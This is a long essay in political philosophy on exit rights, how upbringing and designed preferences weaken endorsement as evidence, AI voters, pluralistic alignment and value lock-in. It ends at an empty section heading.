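Robert Nozick's "framework for utopia", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), starts with a thought experiment. You can create any world you like, with any inhabitants, but each of them can also create a world and leave for it. Your world is stable only if nobody in it would rather live in some other stable world. You can't make yourself king, because your subjects would leave for a world much like yours but without you in charge. In the real-world version, people found communities and attract members. A central authority protects the right to leave and stops communities from invading one another. Nozick wrote that the framework is libertarian but its communities need not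 be. For example, a community may abolish private property or ban books if its members accept this.

Nozick excluded what he called imperialistic utopians, who want to force everyone into one kind of community. He allowed missionary utopians, who also want everyone to live in one way but rely on persuasion. He admitted that people would move less freely between real communities than between his imaginary worlds, because moving is costly and some communities would try to stop their members from finding out about alternatives.

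Chandran Kukathas's *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) argues for a less demanding liberalism. He compares a good society to islands in a sea of mutual toleration. People may associate on any terms they like and may leave, and no authority has a duty to make them equal or autonomous. Kukathas accepts that some communities would be harsh, with parents arranging marriages or refusing their children ordinary medical care. He worries more about a central power strong enough to correct these practices, because it could impose its own mistakes on everyone.

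In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka argues that people can live well only by their own beliefs, and that they must be free to question those beliefs because they might be wrong. He values minority cultures because they give their members options to choose among. He would therefore allow a minority protection against outsiders, such as limits on who can buy its land, but not the power to restrict its own members' basic liberties. However, he thinks a state has little more right to impose liberal principles on a self-governing national minority than on a foreign country, so it should rely on persuasion and incentives except in cases like slavery.

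| Design | What a community may do to its members | What everyone has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | Almost anything they have agreed to | Members may leave, no community may conquer another, and a central authority enforces both rules |
| Kukathas's archipelago | Almost anything except keep them there | Members may leave, and communities tolerate one another |
| Kymlicka's liberalism | Hold them to a shared way of life, but not restrict their basic liberties | Everyone may question and revise their beliefs, though outsiders often shouldn't enforce this |

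All three exclude the conqueror. They differ most over places like the valley. Kukathas would leave it alone as long as its members were free to go. Nozick would too, though he thought children somehow had to learn about the alternatives, and that knowledge would be enough to end this particular faith. Kymlicka would object to any rule that kept adults from hearing rival teachings. His reluctance to intervene might not protect the valley, because he has national minorities in mind and the valley's people are a religious minority.

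These designs depend heavily on the right to leave, as a comparison with the Ottoman Empire shows. Under the millet system, Orthodox Christians, Armenian Christians and Jews ran their own religious affairs and their own courts for matters such as marriage and inheritance. Historians disagree about how systematic this was early on, but it lasted in some form for centuries. Non-Muslims paid a special tax and ranked below Muslims, though they were often safer than religious minorities in Christian Europe. Kymlicka compares the arrangement to a federation of theocracies. The groups tolerated one another, but a dissenter within a group had little protection. Christians could convert to Islam, but Ottoman courts could sentence people to death for leaving it, and did so as late as 1843.

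One-way exit from a group can have large effects over time. Suppose that 2% of the Christians in each generation became Muslims, nobody went back, and both groups had equally large families. The Christian community would shrink by half in about 34 generations and eventually almost disappear. If 1% of Muslims in each generation also became Christians, the population would instead settle at one Christian for every two Muslims. A right to leave every group, including the dominant one, can therefore preserve diversity, but only if people actually move in both directions. Not many people raised in modern cities join strict religious communities.

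### Leaving a Hutterite colony

The Hutterites are one such community. They are Anabaptist Christians who live in farming colonies, mostly in western Canada and the northern United States, and hold all their property in common. In the 1960s the Interlake Colony in Manitoba expelled several men who had joined another church, the Radio Church of God. The men, who had worked for the colony for years, asked the courts for a share of its assets.

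In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give expelled members of a Hutterite colony a share of its assets. The colony's articles of association gave it ownership of everything and gave nothing to members who left or were expelled. The majority held the men to that agreement and accepted that Hutterites do not separate their farming from their religion. Justice Pigeon dissented because he thought that religious freedom includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church can't make rules that take this freedom away from its members, who are hardly free to leave if they have to abandon everything.

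Liberals can support either side, because they think people should be able to form a community that owns everything jointly and also to change their religion without becoming destitute. Kymlicka finds Pigeon's reasoning closer to the liberal idea of freedom of conscience. Kukathas holds that people are still free to leave even when the high cost makes leaving difficult.

Giving departing members a share need not make the others poorer. If 100 members own land and equipment worth $10 million and one leaves with a hundredth of it, the remaining 99 still have $100,000 each. But the colony would have to raise the cash, perhaps by selling land it needs, and work out each member's share, even though its religion teaches that members own nothing individually. A ruling for the expelled men would therefore have changed life for the Hutterites who stayed, while the ruling against them made every member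 more dependent on the colony's goodwill.

Roughly, a member will leave only if life outside would be better than life inside, even after subtracting what she would lose by leaving. If life outside would be worth 100 to her and she would lose 30 by leaving, she will stay until her life in the colony is worth less than 70. In Nozick's imaginary worlds people lose nothing by leaving, so a community that treats people badly soon has no members. Leaders of a real community can treat members badly without driving them out, because members would lose something by leaving.

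Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that exit is least available to those who need it most. Girls in many patriarchal groups get less education than boys, marry younger, and learn early that a good woman obeys. With no trade or money, a woman might value life outside at only 50, and losing her children and family might reduce that by 40. Her life inside could then fall to 10 before leaving made sense. The upbringing that makes her life inside worse also makes it harder to leave. It also weakens her position if she stays, because she can't threaten to leave and expect the elders to take notice, as a man with a trade can.

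This makes it hard to learn much from people staying. North America had about 440 Hutterites in 1880 and more than 8,500 in 1950, mainly because they had very large families and few members left the community. This growth shows that illiberal communities, unlike the faith in the valley, can thrive alongside a liberal society, but it doesn't show how many members were content and how many couldn't afford to leave.

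According to Weinstock, Galston thinks that exit is meaningful only if people know about other ways of life, can assess them, can psychologically regard them as real options, and have the skills to take part in at least some of them. Weinstock finds these conditions plausible but says they look very much like a programme for making everyone autonomous. To meet them, the state would have to counteract much of what strict communities teach, including in their schools. Weinstock concludes that liberals who stress toleration face a dilemma. If the right of exit is thin, they abandon women and children, and if it is thick, they differ little in practice from liberals who promote autonomy.

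The dilemma is real, but some policies fall between its two sides. A state can give a small grant to anyone who leaves a community, fund shelters, enforce divorce and custody rights, and offer job training to adults who have already left. These measures make leaving easier or life outside better, and none of them requires an official to declare that a community's teachings are false. They would have helped the expelled Hutterites a good deal. They would do little for someone who has never been able to imagine leaving, and in her case the dilemma remains much as Weinstock describes it.

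Weinstock also asks liberals who promote autonomy to recognize it in people who stick to a commitment under pressure. These liberals tend to look for it in people who revise their beliefs. If they recognized both, they would be slower to assume that someone who stays in a strict community must have failed to think.

### People who would rather not explore

Schliesser objected that MacAskill's exploratory values make little room for people who are closed-minded or morally cautious. He found no political or social theory in MacAskill's book that takes such deep disagreement into account. The book also seems never to use the word "conscience", which surprised him because its main example of moral progress is the Quaker campaign against slavery. Benjamin Lay, the Quaker who inspired that campaign, appealed to conscience.

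Schliesser borrows the idea from Kukathas, who thinks people's basic interest is in "not being forced to embrace, or become implicated, in ends we find repugnant", rather than in choosing their own ends. Schliesser agrees that being implicated in something you think evil is very bad, but he doesn't adopt the rest of Kukathas's political theory. He expects longtermists to meet indignation and political resistance if they promote ends that many people find repugnant, and mentions MacAskill's views on human enhancement as an example.

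MacAskill could reply that closed-minded people would do well in his exploratory world. They could found a charter city, keep their own customs and never explore anything. For many of them this would be enough. If they can object only to practices that implicate them, their demands on everyone else are also fairly modest. A town that rejects genetic enhancement could refuse it for its own children and ask not to pay taxes for other people's clinics. It could not reasonably claim to be implicated just because a clinic existed somewhere.

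The morally cautious are harder to satisfy, because their concern may be about what anybody does. Suppose a group thinks there is a small chance that redesigning human embryos is a terrible wrong, and that nobody should take the risk. If there are 100 independent communities, each with a 3% chance of trying it, the chance that none of them does is 0.97^100, or about 5%. There is therefore about a 95% chance that at least one community tries it, even though 97 of the 100 would be expected not to. More variety makes this worse, whether the communities belong to one liberal order or to many separate ones, because it adds places where someone might go ahead.

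When one attempt at something is enough to change things for everybody, no arrangement can satisfy both the people who want to try it and the cautious people who want nobody to. A worldwide ban would give cautious people what they want by stopping everyone else from trying. Letting each community decide for itself favors those who want to try. Defenders of that policy may be right to favor them on most such questions, but they can't also claim that it gives cautious people an equal chance to live in the world they want.

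### What a guaranteed exit still imposes

The least demanding order that liberals could still recognise as theirs would probably guarantee only that people can leave their communities. Communities could censor, arrange marriages and ignore elections, as long as they let members go. Galston would think this too little, since he also wants states to prevent great evils, but even this order imposes constraints on every community.

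Open-ended liberal pluralism requires every community to treat membership as something a person can end. Many traditions don't see membership that way. A people may believe that a covenant binds their descendants from birth, and some schools of religious law treat apostasy as a crime. A caste society could hardly function if the lowest castes were free to leave their work. Such communities could keep their rituals and rulers, but they would have to stop enforcing a rule that may be central to their identity.

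The right to leave also requires somewhere to go, and people would have nowhere if every community in Kukathas's archipelago refused newcomers. Either some communities must have a duty to admit newcomers, which limits their freedom to choose their own members, or the right depends on at least one community staying open by choice. That community would also have to be tolerably pleasant, or few people would move there. So an order with no liberal aims beyond protecting exit may still depend on containing at least one fairly liberal community.

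Exit is not a purely liberal idea. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let princes in the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, and let subjects who disagreed sell their property and move away with their families. In this respect it was more generous than the Interlake Colony. The princes wanted to stop fighting and were glad to be rid of dissenters, but they had no interest in anyone's autonomy. The treaty didn't cover Anabaptists, whom both sides persecuted. The Hutterites have their own reason to value voluntary membership, since they baptise people only when they are old enough to choose it.

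People can therefore accept a right of exit for the sake of peace, or because they think forced faith is worthless. Those are reasons for particular communities to let people leave. But guaranteeing exit everywhere, including against communities that reject those reasons, ranks an individual's decision to leave above the claims of family, nation and God, and that ranking is a substantive value. Liberals share it with some religious traditions, and it is far less demanding than Kymlicka's ideal of autonomy, but an elder who believes apostates must not be allowed to leave is unlikely to find it neutral.

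Whether such an order would be a lock-in depends a lot on who enforces it. Rulers of the separate communities could hold almost any values compatible with letting people leave, including theocratic ones, so their values would vary far more than in a world where every government was liberal. But some communities will try to keep their members by force, and only a stronger power can stop them. If that power could overrule every community for a million years, the communities would remain diverse only as long as it chose to enforce nothing beyond the right to leave. Kukathas would rather not create such a power. Without one, liberal values are unlikely to be locked in permanently, but a woman whose community has decided to keep her would probably have no reliable way to leave.

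## Shaping the people and AI systems that will judge the order

Liberal schools, newspapers and parents help form the opinions of the people who praise the liberal order, much as a theocracy's schools form the opinions of believers. This weakens the evidence when liberals take it as a sign their order is good that most people never try to leave the society that raised them and many say they are glad to live there. If a liberal order lasted a million years, it would have shaped nearly everyone who ever judged it.

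### How much endorsement proves

A person's approval of a social order is weak evidence that the order is right if she would probably have approved of it even if it were wrong. Suppose 90% of people raised in liberal societies would endorse liberalism if it were the right order, and 85% would endorse it if it were the wrong one. Someone who gives liberalism a 50% chance of being right, and then meets a random citizen who endorses it, should raise that chance to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.85), or about 51%. If citizens' opinions were independent, the share of endorsements among a million of them would settle whether liberalism is right. But their opinions aren't independent, because the same kind of upbringing influenced all of them.

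This argument applies to every order. Confucian officials had spent their youth studying the Confucian classics, and the people who took part in a long reflection would also have been shaped by the societies they grew up in. So the argument doesn't show that liberalism is worse than its rivals. But it may be a bigger problem for liberals than for a theocrat, who claims authority from God and doesn't need the agreement of the governed.

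Liberals can reply that their citizens hear the other side. If people who have listened to good arguments for theocracy still prefer elections, their preference should count for more. Suppose that 80% of such people endorse liberalism if it is right and only 60% if it is wrong. One endorsement then raises the chance that liberalism is right from 50% to about 57%. This is an improvement, but only if the exposure can change people's minds, which a textbook with one page on each of the world's religions probably couldn't.

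People who grew up outside the liberal order are better judges of it. Someone who leaves a dictatorship and comes to prefer elections didn't learn that preference at school, although higher wages may be the main reason for it. If the whole world were liberal, there would be no more such outsiders.

### The Amish and high school

Strict communities try to keep their children from hearing opposing views, and American courts have had to decide how much of this the law allows. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Amish parents refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen, although state law required attendance until sixteen. They accepted reading and arithmetic but objected to two years of high school, where their children would be surrounded by worldly values at an age when they were still becoming Amish. The Supreme Court sided with the parents. It thought compulsory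 attendance seriously threatened the Amish community, which might have to assimilate or move somewhere more tolerant.

In *Multiculturalism and the Religious Right*, the political theorist Stephen Macedo describes how Chief Justice Burger praised the Amish for committing few crimes, refusing welfare and resembling Thomas Jefferson's ideal of the sturdy independent farmer. The Amish seem to have won their case partly because they had virtues that outsiders already admired, and an equally sincere sect without those virtues might have had more trouble.

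The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* quotes an Amish teacher in Delaware, who had herself left school after the eighth grade, as saying that year, "Since we lead a simple life, this is all the education we require." Her satisfaction is weak evidence because she was judging the upbringing that had formed her, and the same is true of a liberal's satisfaction.

According to Legal Dictionary's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, Justice Douglas objected that the Court had considered only the parents' beliefs, and he wanted to send the case back to learn the children's wishes. Asking the children seems fair to them, but their answers would have been hard to interpret. At fourteen, their answers would have reflected an Amish upbringing, and by sixteen, after two years of high school, they would also have reflected a liberal one. By the time a child is old enough to choose between the two,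 at least one has already influenced her.

### The readers in Hawkins County

The parents in *Mozert v. Hawkins* asked for much less than the Amish did. In 1983 the public schools of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a series of Holt, Rinehart and Winston readers for the first eight grades. Vicki Frost, who described herself as a born-again Christian, found a story about telepathy in her daughter's book. She spent more than 200 hours reviewing the series and listed seventeen kinds of material she found offensive, including evolution, magic and pacifism, but she objected most to the message of the series as a whole. At first some schools let children use other books in another room. The school board ended this in November, and schools suspended children who refused to read the Holt books.

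Seven families sued, and a trial judge ruled that their children could skip the reading classes. A federal appeals court reversed the decision. Chief Judge Lively (1987), in *Mozert v. Hawkins City Board of Education*, held that the schools had only exposed the children to other ideas, without making them affirm or deny a belief or do anything their religion forbade. Frost had testified that her family could not accept other religious views "on an equal basis with ours". Lively answered that the schools were asking for civil tolerance, not religious tolerance. Pupils had to live and let live, but could go on thinking that everyone else's religion was false.

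Lively also distinguished the case from *Yoder*. The Amish were preparing their children for a separate life, whereas these parents wanted theirs to have all the skills modern society requires. These parents could also use church schools or teach at home. Most of them did, but one boy went back to the public school because his family couldn't afford anything else. They lost their case for taking their children out of one class, even though the Amish parents had won the right to take theirs out of high school altogether.

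### Whether exposure teaches a doctrine

The legal scholar Nomi Stolzenberg argues in *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out* that the courts missed the most challenging part of the parents' complaint. A course that presents many beliefs side by side, without saying which are true, teaches children to see religion as a matter of personal opinion and to value choice, toleration and their own reasoning. Lively had pointed out that a pupil was free to give the biblical interpretation of a story, but the parents wanted their children to learn the correct interpretation rather than be free to choose one.

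The complaint is much older than the case. As Stolzenberg explains, American fundamentalism grew partly in reaction to nineteenth-century German scholars who studied the Bible with historical and literary methods, found discrepancies and came to doubt that God was its author. Anyone who checks scripture for mistakes has already set aside the belief that it cannot contain any, even though the scholars' method looks neutral because it could in principle have found none.

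Stolzenberg finds the same problem among writers who want to protect religious communities. They tend to defend a faith as a culture or way of life, whereas its members believe it is true. She leaves open whether the US Constitution forbids this kind of teaching.

It is also uncertain how much a reading class changes anyone. Stolzenberg discusses evidence from the legal scholar Tyll van Geel that schools have little effect on pupils' political beliefs. People with more schooling are more attached to democratic values, but they may have been different to begin with. Stolzenberg answers that schools could make liberal values somewhat more common without making anyone's commitment unshakeable. If van Geel is right, that helps liberals who cite their citizens' approval, because the approval is stronger evidence if schools did little to produce it.

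Macedo, by contrast, defends the shaping. He concedes that the Hawkins County parents "have a point", since the readers did make it harder for them to pass on their faith. But he thinks a liberal democracy can't last unless its citizens support its basic institutions and respect one another's rights, and that it has to educate them to do so. In his view, liberal institutions shape people's deepest moral commitments to support liberalism, and it is legitimate for them to do so. He finds the Amish politically easier to exempt than Protestant fundamentalists because there are fewer of them and they mostly stay out of politics.

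Macedo doesn't want schools to teach a complete philosophy of life. Van Norden (1995) explains in *Van Norden Reviews Macedo* that Macedo separates political liberalism from comprehensive liberalism, which relies on an ideal of life centred on autonomy or individuality. Ebels-Duggan quotes his statement that the basic motive of political liberalism is "the desire to respect reasonable people". This is close to Lively's civil tolerance. If Stolzenberg is right, though, schools will find it hard to teach children to live peacefully with other religions without also teaching them to see their own as one option among many.

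I̲n practice, Macedo's argument is a good defence of the readers, but it makes the endorsement problem worse.

A liberal order needs supportive citizens for the same reason that a theocracy needs loyal believers. Once liberals accept that their schools exist partly to produce supporters, they can't treat those supporters' approval as independent evidence that the order is good. The two systems still differ in degree. Pupils in Hawkins County could argue with the stories they read, and their parents could choose a church school, whereas a strict theocracy might allow neither.

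The law has since moved towards the parents. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), families in Montgomery County, Maryland, wanted their children excused from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the schools must excuse the children while the case continued. The majority said the test is whether a lesson substantially interferes with a child's religious development, and that calling the lesson "exposure" doesn't settle this. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that public schools give children of all faiths a chance to practise living in a multicultural society, and that children will lose that chance if parents can shield them from ideas.

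The majority thought the Maryland books promoted one view of marriage and gender, and it told judges to consider whether schools present such material neutrally or in a way hostile to religion. Stolzenberg's argument is about neutral lessons, so a judge who accepted it would have to go further than the Supreme Court did.

Exemptions may be useful to liberals as well as to the families who ask for them. If some children grow up outside the public schools, a liberal society will have adults who can judge it from a different starting point and might notice mistakes that others have learned to overlook. But their own communities will have shaped them too, so their criticism would be a reason to re-examine the order, not proof that it was wrong.

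### Choosing what new beings want

Parents and teachers have never been able to decide exactly what children will believe. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on this. He mentions the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work the same way, in which case it needs newcomers whose views nobody has fixed too firmly in advance.

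MacAskill expects that most new beings will be AI systems, whose preferences their designers can choose. With advanced enough technology, parents could probably choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely loved the regime and was certain never to rebel, so the dictator would not need to spy on it. But MacAskill points out that the same technology could entrench the prevailing moral norms without a dictator, if each generation made sure the next one agreed with it.

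Suppose 70% of parents think eating animals is acceptable and 30% think it is wrong, and all of them design children who will always share their view. If both groups have the same number of children on average, the split will stay at 70 to 30 forever. People would remain free to publish arguments on either side, but those arguments could not persuade anyone. If slaveholders in 1750 had been able to design their children this way, many would presumably have made sure their children never doubted slavery.

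Adults might also make their own values permanent. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot choosing to become permanently certain of a faith, and communities pressuring their members to acquire an unshakeable abhorrence of views the community regards as racist or communist. A liberal society would find this hard to prevent, because liberals usually want to protect people's private choices about their own minds, and many people would think it admirable to make oneself incapable of becoming a fascist. But if nearly everyone did this, the society could no longer revise its limits on acceptable opinion.

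Designing beings to endorse liberalism whether or not it is right also removes whatever evidence their endorsement still provided. Both percentages in the earlier calculation become 100%, so the chance that liberalism is right stays at 50% however many of these beings approve of it.

### Two rules for making AI voters

Goldstein and Salib point out that people can produce AI systems cheaply and tune their preferences. If every AI system had a vote, AI voters could soon outnumber human ones, and whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election by making voters who agreed with them.

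Goldstein and Salib list several possible remedies. The law could deny the vote to AI systems that merely do what their owners want, cap AI systems' total share of the vote, or limit how fast they reproduce. It could also require that reproduction involve "randomized ideological variation, or the installation of basic liberal values". They think many of these rules would have to be in the constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't change them. They don't say which remedy is best, since that depends partly on whether the AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally.

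Random variation and installed values would both stop people from buying votes, but they would affect the electorate very differently. Suppose someone makes 1,000 AI voters before an election between two candidates. If she can choose their views, her candidate gains 1,000 votes. If each AI is equally likely to support either candidate, her candidate gains nothing on average, and the typical net gain or loss is about 32 votes. The second case is somewhat like that of human parents, who can't be sure how their children will vote.

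Someone would still have to decide which views to randomise over. If the range included every ideology in history, the rule would keep producing would-be dictators. If each new group started with the same mix of opinions as today's human voters, those opinions would have a lasting advantage, though the new voters could still persuade one another afterwards. If AI systems that started with widely different views debated for years and mostly came to favour liberal democracy, that would be much better evidence for it than the approval of citizens taught in liberal schools.

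Installing liberal values in AI voters would give more security, because voters who could not support a dictator would reliably obstruct one, even in a panic. But they also could not discover that liberalism was mistaken. Macedo's schools try to produce supportive citizens and sometimes fail, so some citizens grow up to be critics, which a reliable method of installing values would prevent.

The installed values could also protect the rule that required them. Suppose that AI systems make up 40% of voters, that all of them oppose repealing the rule, and that repeal needs two-thirds of the votes. Repeal would fail even if every human voted for it, because humans would have only 60% of the votes. If the law capped the AI share at 30%, humans could repeal the rule, but only if more than 95% of them voted for repeal.

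How much is locked in depends on what "basic" means. The least demanding version would install only a willingness to leave office after losing an election, with every other opinion left to chance. It would protect elections but let AI voters disagree about religion, property and the good life. A more demanding version might include the belief that everyone should live autonomously, which many human citizens don't share. Even the least demanding version would keep these AI voters from ever concluding that elections should end.

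Goldstein and Salib worry less about value lock-in than MacAskill does, partly because they measure social welfare by how far people get what they prefer, and markets can help with that even if nobody's values improve. This measure becomes less useful once people can choose what new beings prefer. A society could score well by creating beings who want only what it already has plenty of. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that lock-in might be more worrying on other theories of welfare.

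### Where pluralistic AI still has a floor

Developers already decide which values AI systems express, and although these systems don't vote yet, more than a billion people use them. Researchers on pluralistic alignment try to make AI systems reflect many value systems instead of one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways of doing this. A model can present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, adopt a particular perspective when a user asks for it, or give each answer as often as a given population would.

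Each of these methods leaves a decision for someone to make. A developer who wants a model to present all reasonable answers has to decide which ones are reasonable. A developer who wants a model to adopt different perspectives has to decide which ones to allow, and might allow that of a Hutterite elder but not that of someone planning to punish apostates. Matching a population's views avoids judging them, but somebody has to choose the population, and an AI that matches the views of 2026 may help to preserve them.

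Developers can also narrow the range by accident. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. Developers often train models by asking people to choose between several answers that a model has written. The paper found that when the answers are too alike, these choices can't reveal the full variety of people's preferences. If an elder from the valley had to choose among four answers that all treated faith as a personal journey, the developer would record a preference for one of them and never learn that the elder disliked them all. The paper recommends deliberately generating answers that differ. This would help, but developers would still decide which answers were too harmful to offer.

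Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its AI models to have. It combines pluralism with fixed minimum standards. Anthropic wants Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews could reasonably accept, and to be wary of making the world less diverse. By default, Claude should also present contested political questions fairly and keep its own opinions on them to itself.

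The floor includes a short list of things that Claude must never do, whatever anyone argues. Most of them, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, would be unacceptable to nearly every tradition. Another is helping any person or group to seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. Anthropic tells Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether people gained it through a fair process, whether they use it openly, and whether elections, courts or a free press can hold them to account. A liberal would easily accept these tests, but a ruler who claimed to answer only to God would fail at least the last one.

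Anthropic also wants Claude, for now, not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI systems, even when Claude judges that undermining them would be right. Its reason is that training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. This argument from error correction is fairly strong while people have few other ways to check what an AI values. The restriction protects people's ability to change Claude's values, so this part of the floor need not make those values permanent. But the people who can change them are mostly at Anthropic, and the users whose opinions Claude may influence have much less say.

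Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it, so the company doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. It also says it wants to know where Claude disagrees, and disagreement could be much more informative. Suppose training would make a model endorse such a document 99% of the time if the document was right and 97% of the time if it was wrong. Starting from even odds, an endorsement would raise the chance that the document was right to only about 50.5%, while an objection would raise the chance that it was wrong to 75%. But an objection might be an accident of training, so developers would have to examine the model's reasons before changing anything.

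## Which futures a liberal order closes off

A liberal order closes off a future if it makes that future unreachable, or so unlikely that it no longer counts as an option. Installing liberal values in AI voters would close off some futures, as would guaranteeing that people can leave any community. Three of these futures have had many supporters over the centuries: a world united by one faith, a civilisation that directs all its resources to one conception of the good, and a permanent hierarchy in which birth decides who rules and who serves.

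A liberal order could close off these futures by prohibiting them, by letting the people who want them lose out in competition, or by letting so many owners divide up the available resources that nobody could ever recombine them. Only the prohibitions would appear in law, so they are the easiest to notice and argue about.

### Prohibition

Permanent hierarchy is the clearest example of a future that a liberal order closes off, because liberals have to forbid it outright. People could still choose to serve a noble family, and their children might choose the same, but nobody could bind their grandchildren to it. Even if each generation had a 99% chance of renewing the arrangement, it would more likely than not end within 69 generations, or about 1,700 years.

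Missionaries could convert everyone on Earth to one faith without breaking a liberal law, but the converts' children would be free to leave the faith. If one person in 10,000 left in each generation, a world of ten billion believers would still produce a million dissenters every generation. To prevent all dissent, believers would need either a law against leaving, which liberals would forbid, or children incapable of doubt. If the law let parents design their children's beliefs, a liberal order could end up with one permanent faith without the state ever compelling anyone.

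Liberal majorities can also ban things that are not illiberal. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) imagine a broadly liberal society that bans the most valuable goods, perhaps because people find them unnatural or think they would undermine the social order. They compare this to almost every country's ban on most recreational drugs. Suppose some way of altering the brain would give people far better experiences than any human has had. A majority that found this repulsive could ban it without restricting elections or free speech. A later majority could lift the ban, but nobody arguing for that would know from experience what people were missing.

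### Competition among values

Values can also disappear without anyone banning them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson complains that MacAskill mixes up lock-in by takeover with lock-in by competition. Liberal institutions are fairly good at resisting takeovers, but they may do little to stop competition from spreading the fittest values, because competition can work through choices liberals want people to be free to make.

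Saving is one such choice. Suppose that two equally rich groups both earn 3% a year on their wealth. One reinvests all its earnings, while the other spends a third of them. After 1,000 years the first group is about 17,000 times as rich as the second, though it has not cheated or threatened anyone. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, suggests that altruists might gain influence like this, because they would save to help more people later and might have more children. But people can also save for selfish reasons, or out of devotion to a misguided cause.

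The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, considers harsher forms of competition. He thinks the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, may well be false. This is the assumption that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, and then put the resources to better use. His main counterexample is agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to live in the galaxy couldn't copy them without destroying it.

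Negotiation would not help either. Ordinary rivals in an arms race would prefer to spend less on weapons, so each has a reason to make a deal and keep it. The locusts have no such reason, because they don't want the resources for anything else. Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps for good values, such as refusing to lie, protecting frail humans, or stopping to think about whether a profitable strategy causes suffering. He also warns against taking much comfort from the success of liberal economies, since about a century of evidence is little basis for judging them against all the political systems that might compete with them.

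AI could make such competition much faster. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) describes a worry from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. AI systems can copy themselves very quickly, so their numbers might grow until each had barely enough resources to keep running. Values that didn't help them compete would then disappear.

An order that stays open may therefore not stay plural, though there are some reasons to hope it will. Carlsmith points out that competitiveness has no single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. If theocrats tended to outcompete merchants, merchants outcompeted soldiers and soldiers outcompeted theocrats, all three might last indefinitely. He also thinks that a world of locusts might be a constantly changing ecosystem instead of endless copies. But the agents in it might compete in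 different ways and still care about the same things, just as rainforest species live very differently even though natural selection has shaped all of them to leave descendants.

Goldstein and Salib expect competition to improve values. They compare a moral visionary, who retreats to the desert to avoid hearing anything that might change his mind, with an evangelist, who preaches to everyone. The visionary may die there without followers. The evangelist spreads his views, but any conversation might change them. If open exchange favours true ideas over merely catchy ones, morals should improve over time. Liberals who care mainly about truth would welcome this, but the visionary is much like the believers in the valley, and fewer communities like theirs would survive. The outcome would be worse if catchiness counted for more than truth, because society would lose that variety without becoming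 wiser.

MacAskill wants to limit competition so that it doesn't decide which values survive. One of his suggestions is international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to enforce such rules might itself take over and lock in everyone's values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulators than under competition alone. He also suspects that many people favour regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose.

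Carlsmith takes this danger seriously, comparing such controls to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him. But he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of constraint on competition, at least to stop locust-like agents, which live to expand. Hanson's objection is strongest against an authority that could control every country's population and growth. An authority that could only stop people from creating locust-like agents would have less power to abuse, but it would still need to inspect every laboratory where someone might create one. Liberals who want variety to last for millions of years would have to accept the risks of either having such an authority or doing without it.

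### Dividing up the stars

Dispersal into space could fix who holds most resources without anyone losing a competition. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers what happens if star systems are defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to conquer. Whoever got a star system first could then keep it for as long as they liked. If systems went to whoever reached them first, the groups with the most power when settlement began would hold most of the resources indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners could later trade or give away their stars, but MacAskill thinks the first allocation would still greatly influence the final one.

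This could happen surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. People might give away most of the resources humanity will ever have before thinking much about how to use them.

Once thousands of owners had secure claims, a civilisation that wanted to devote everything to one conception of the good would need every owner to agree. If there were 1,000 owners, and each independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be about one in 23,000. On average, 990 would agree, which might be close enough for people who only want as much of something as possible, but would not satisfy those who wanted all of space left untouched or no suffering anywhere.

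Goldstein and Salib think that worries about the first allocation repeat one of Marx's mistakes. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Goldstein and Salib think that trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, and that an owner who holds out for a better price gives others a reason to invent substitutes. If a firm still becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

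This is a good reason to expect ownership to change, but it relies on conditions that might not hold in space. The US government could break up Standard Oil because the company couldn't defend itself against the state, but the owners of star systems that are easier to defend than to attack could resist. Inventors can find substitutes for oil, but perhaps not for matter and energy in general. Goldstein and Salib also warn that splitting a resource among too many owners makes it costly to use, because any of them can hold out for a higher price. They use this to argue against giving everyone an equal share, but anyone who later tried to recombine the shares would face the same problem.

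### The best future as a narrow target

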